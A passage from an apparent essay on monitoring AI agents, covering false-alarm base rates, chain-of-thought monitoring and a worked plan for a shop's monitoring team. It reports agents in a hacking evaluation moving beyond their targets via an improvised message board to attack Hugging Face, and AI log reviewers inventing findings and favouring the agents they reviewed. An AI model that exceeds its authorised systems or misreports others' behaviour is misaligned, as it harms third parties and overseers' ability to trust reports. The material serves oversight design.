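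Part of their answer was that errors have serious consequences in intrusion detection and that ordinary network traffic varies enormously. They also described a "semantic gap" between finding that traffic is abnormal and telling an operator what it means. An operator who learns that a computer has sent an unusual amount of data still has to find out whether the cause is an attack or a new backup schedule. They advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to be clear about which attacks it is meant to detect.

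As with the bank's frauds, the rarer the harm, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. On average it raises 9.9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.1% of the alarms are correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, whereas the lowest rate in the table of prompt tests was 2%.

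The same detector would appear to perform very well on the agents that used the message board. With 700 participants among 1,200, it would raise 693 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. However, a detector that depended on the attack being rare would not detect 99% of the participants in this group.

A second detector can reduce the number of alarms. If it had the same error rates, examined only the 10,000 alarms, and made errors independently of the first, it would flag about 9.8 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones. Nearly 9% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But assuming independence is optimistic, because a strange but harmless session is likely to trigger both detectors.

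The base rate is also a problem for specific detectors, such as a fraud classifier, because they make mistakes too. Their advantages over a general detector are that developers can measure their errors on known examples of the harm and that each alarm comes with a suggested reason. A reviewer can tell where to look first from "possible attempt to open another user's files" but not from "anomaly score 0.97".

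Much of the dispute is about whether harmful behaviour has to be unusual. Ganguly and colleagues claim that attacks on a model must depart from the regularities of natural language to work. That is plausible for strings of odd characters, but a dangerous question can also be short, polite and grammatical. Their own results support this objection, since the detector raised far more false alarms on JailbreakBench, HarmBench and XSTest than on AdvBench. They also acknowledge that subtle attacks remain difficult to detect.

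The two sides are also closer than they sound, because a collection of 40,000 harmless prompts is itself a specification of what is acceptable, made with examples instead of rules. If the collection included no questions about medicines, the detector might flag a nurse's question about a drug.

When an agent has a clear task, it is better to start by checking each session against what the user authorised, because that standard still applies when most agents misbehave. Unusualness is then most useful for choosing which of the remaining sessions people should read. The first case of a failure may be found because it looks odd, and a specific detector can then look for the next one. OpenAI does something similar when it turns failures seen in use into new tests.

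### What OpenAI says it monitors

The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model mostly checks for specified harms. It reviews each session as a whole for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

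OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. The post gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its behaviour in the reruns, which makes the comparison less exact.

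Such a monitor helps only when it is switched on. METR reports that OpenAI intentionally turned off its hacking classifiers during the ExploitGym evaluation, and thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the agents' actions. The classifiers were off because the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI argues in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but this is a hypothetical claim made after the event.

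According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI now gives much more attention to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and looks more closely at the tools agents use and the actions they take. In a separate statement, OpenAI says it is devoting significantly more computing power to this monitoring so that it can intervene sooner.

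Including the chain of thought in the representation can distinguish behaviour that looks identical in a log of actions. For example, two agents may make the same upload, but one's reasoning may describe making a backup while the other's mentions that it has no permission. This resembles mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind an output, but it uses the model's written reasoning instead of its internal activity. It works only as far as the written reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour.

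Good detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The employees on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

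The alert concerned agents in a hacking test, so the staff had to judge from context whether the hacking was normal for the test or whether the agents had gone beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. That decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, but strange network activity is expected in such a test, and people who deal with many false alarms learn to doubt new alerts.

Reviewing such activity is slow and expensive. METR had about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. It spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per log, although some of that paid for other analysis. At the same price, checking the 10,000 alarms in the earlier example would cost about $3 million.

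The AI reviewers were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading, and so described its behaviour too favourably. METR found no specific case of the reviewing model being deliberately misleading, but could not rule this out because the model had itself taken part in the attack.

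### What a monitoring team has to write down

A team that monitors agents makes at least five choices, and a detector's error rates mean little to anyone who does not know them. For example, a shop might use an agent to answer customers and order stock in 10,000 sessions a day. Its team could record the following:

| Choice | What the shop writes down | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
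| Reference behaviour | 20,000 past sessions that two employees have checked | Using all of last month's sessions could teach the detector that an existing fault is normal |
| Context | the customer's request, and a list of people whom the agent may email | Without these, an email to a supplier looks the same in every task |
| Representation | the full sequence of actions, with recipients, contents and the agent's written reasoning | Daily totals would show a burst of emails but not what was in them |
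| Threshold | the 50 sessions with the highest scores each day, plus every breach of a fixed rule | A fixed score could produce 5 alarms one day and 500 the next |
| Who reviews alarms | an employee who did not start the session and has authority to stop it | The person who started it knows the task better but may be keen to see it finished |

The shop sets the threshold according to how many alarms its employees have time to read. If they can read 50 alarms for every 10,000 sessions, the shop flags 0.5% of sessions whether or not anything is wrong, so it can't infer the number of faults from the number of alarms.

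That becomes a problem on a day when a faulty update affects 300 sessions, because at least 250 of them will fall outside the top 50. The shop should therefore also count the sessions that score above last month's cutoff for the top 50. If that count rises from about 50 to 300, the employee on duty should pause the agent before reading the individual alarms.
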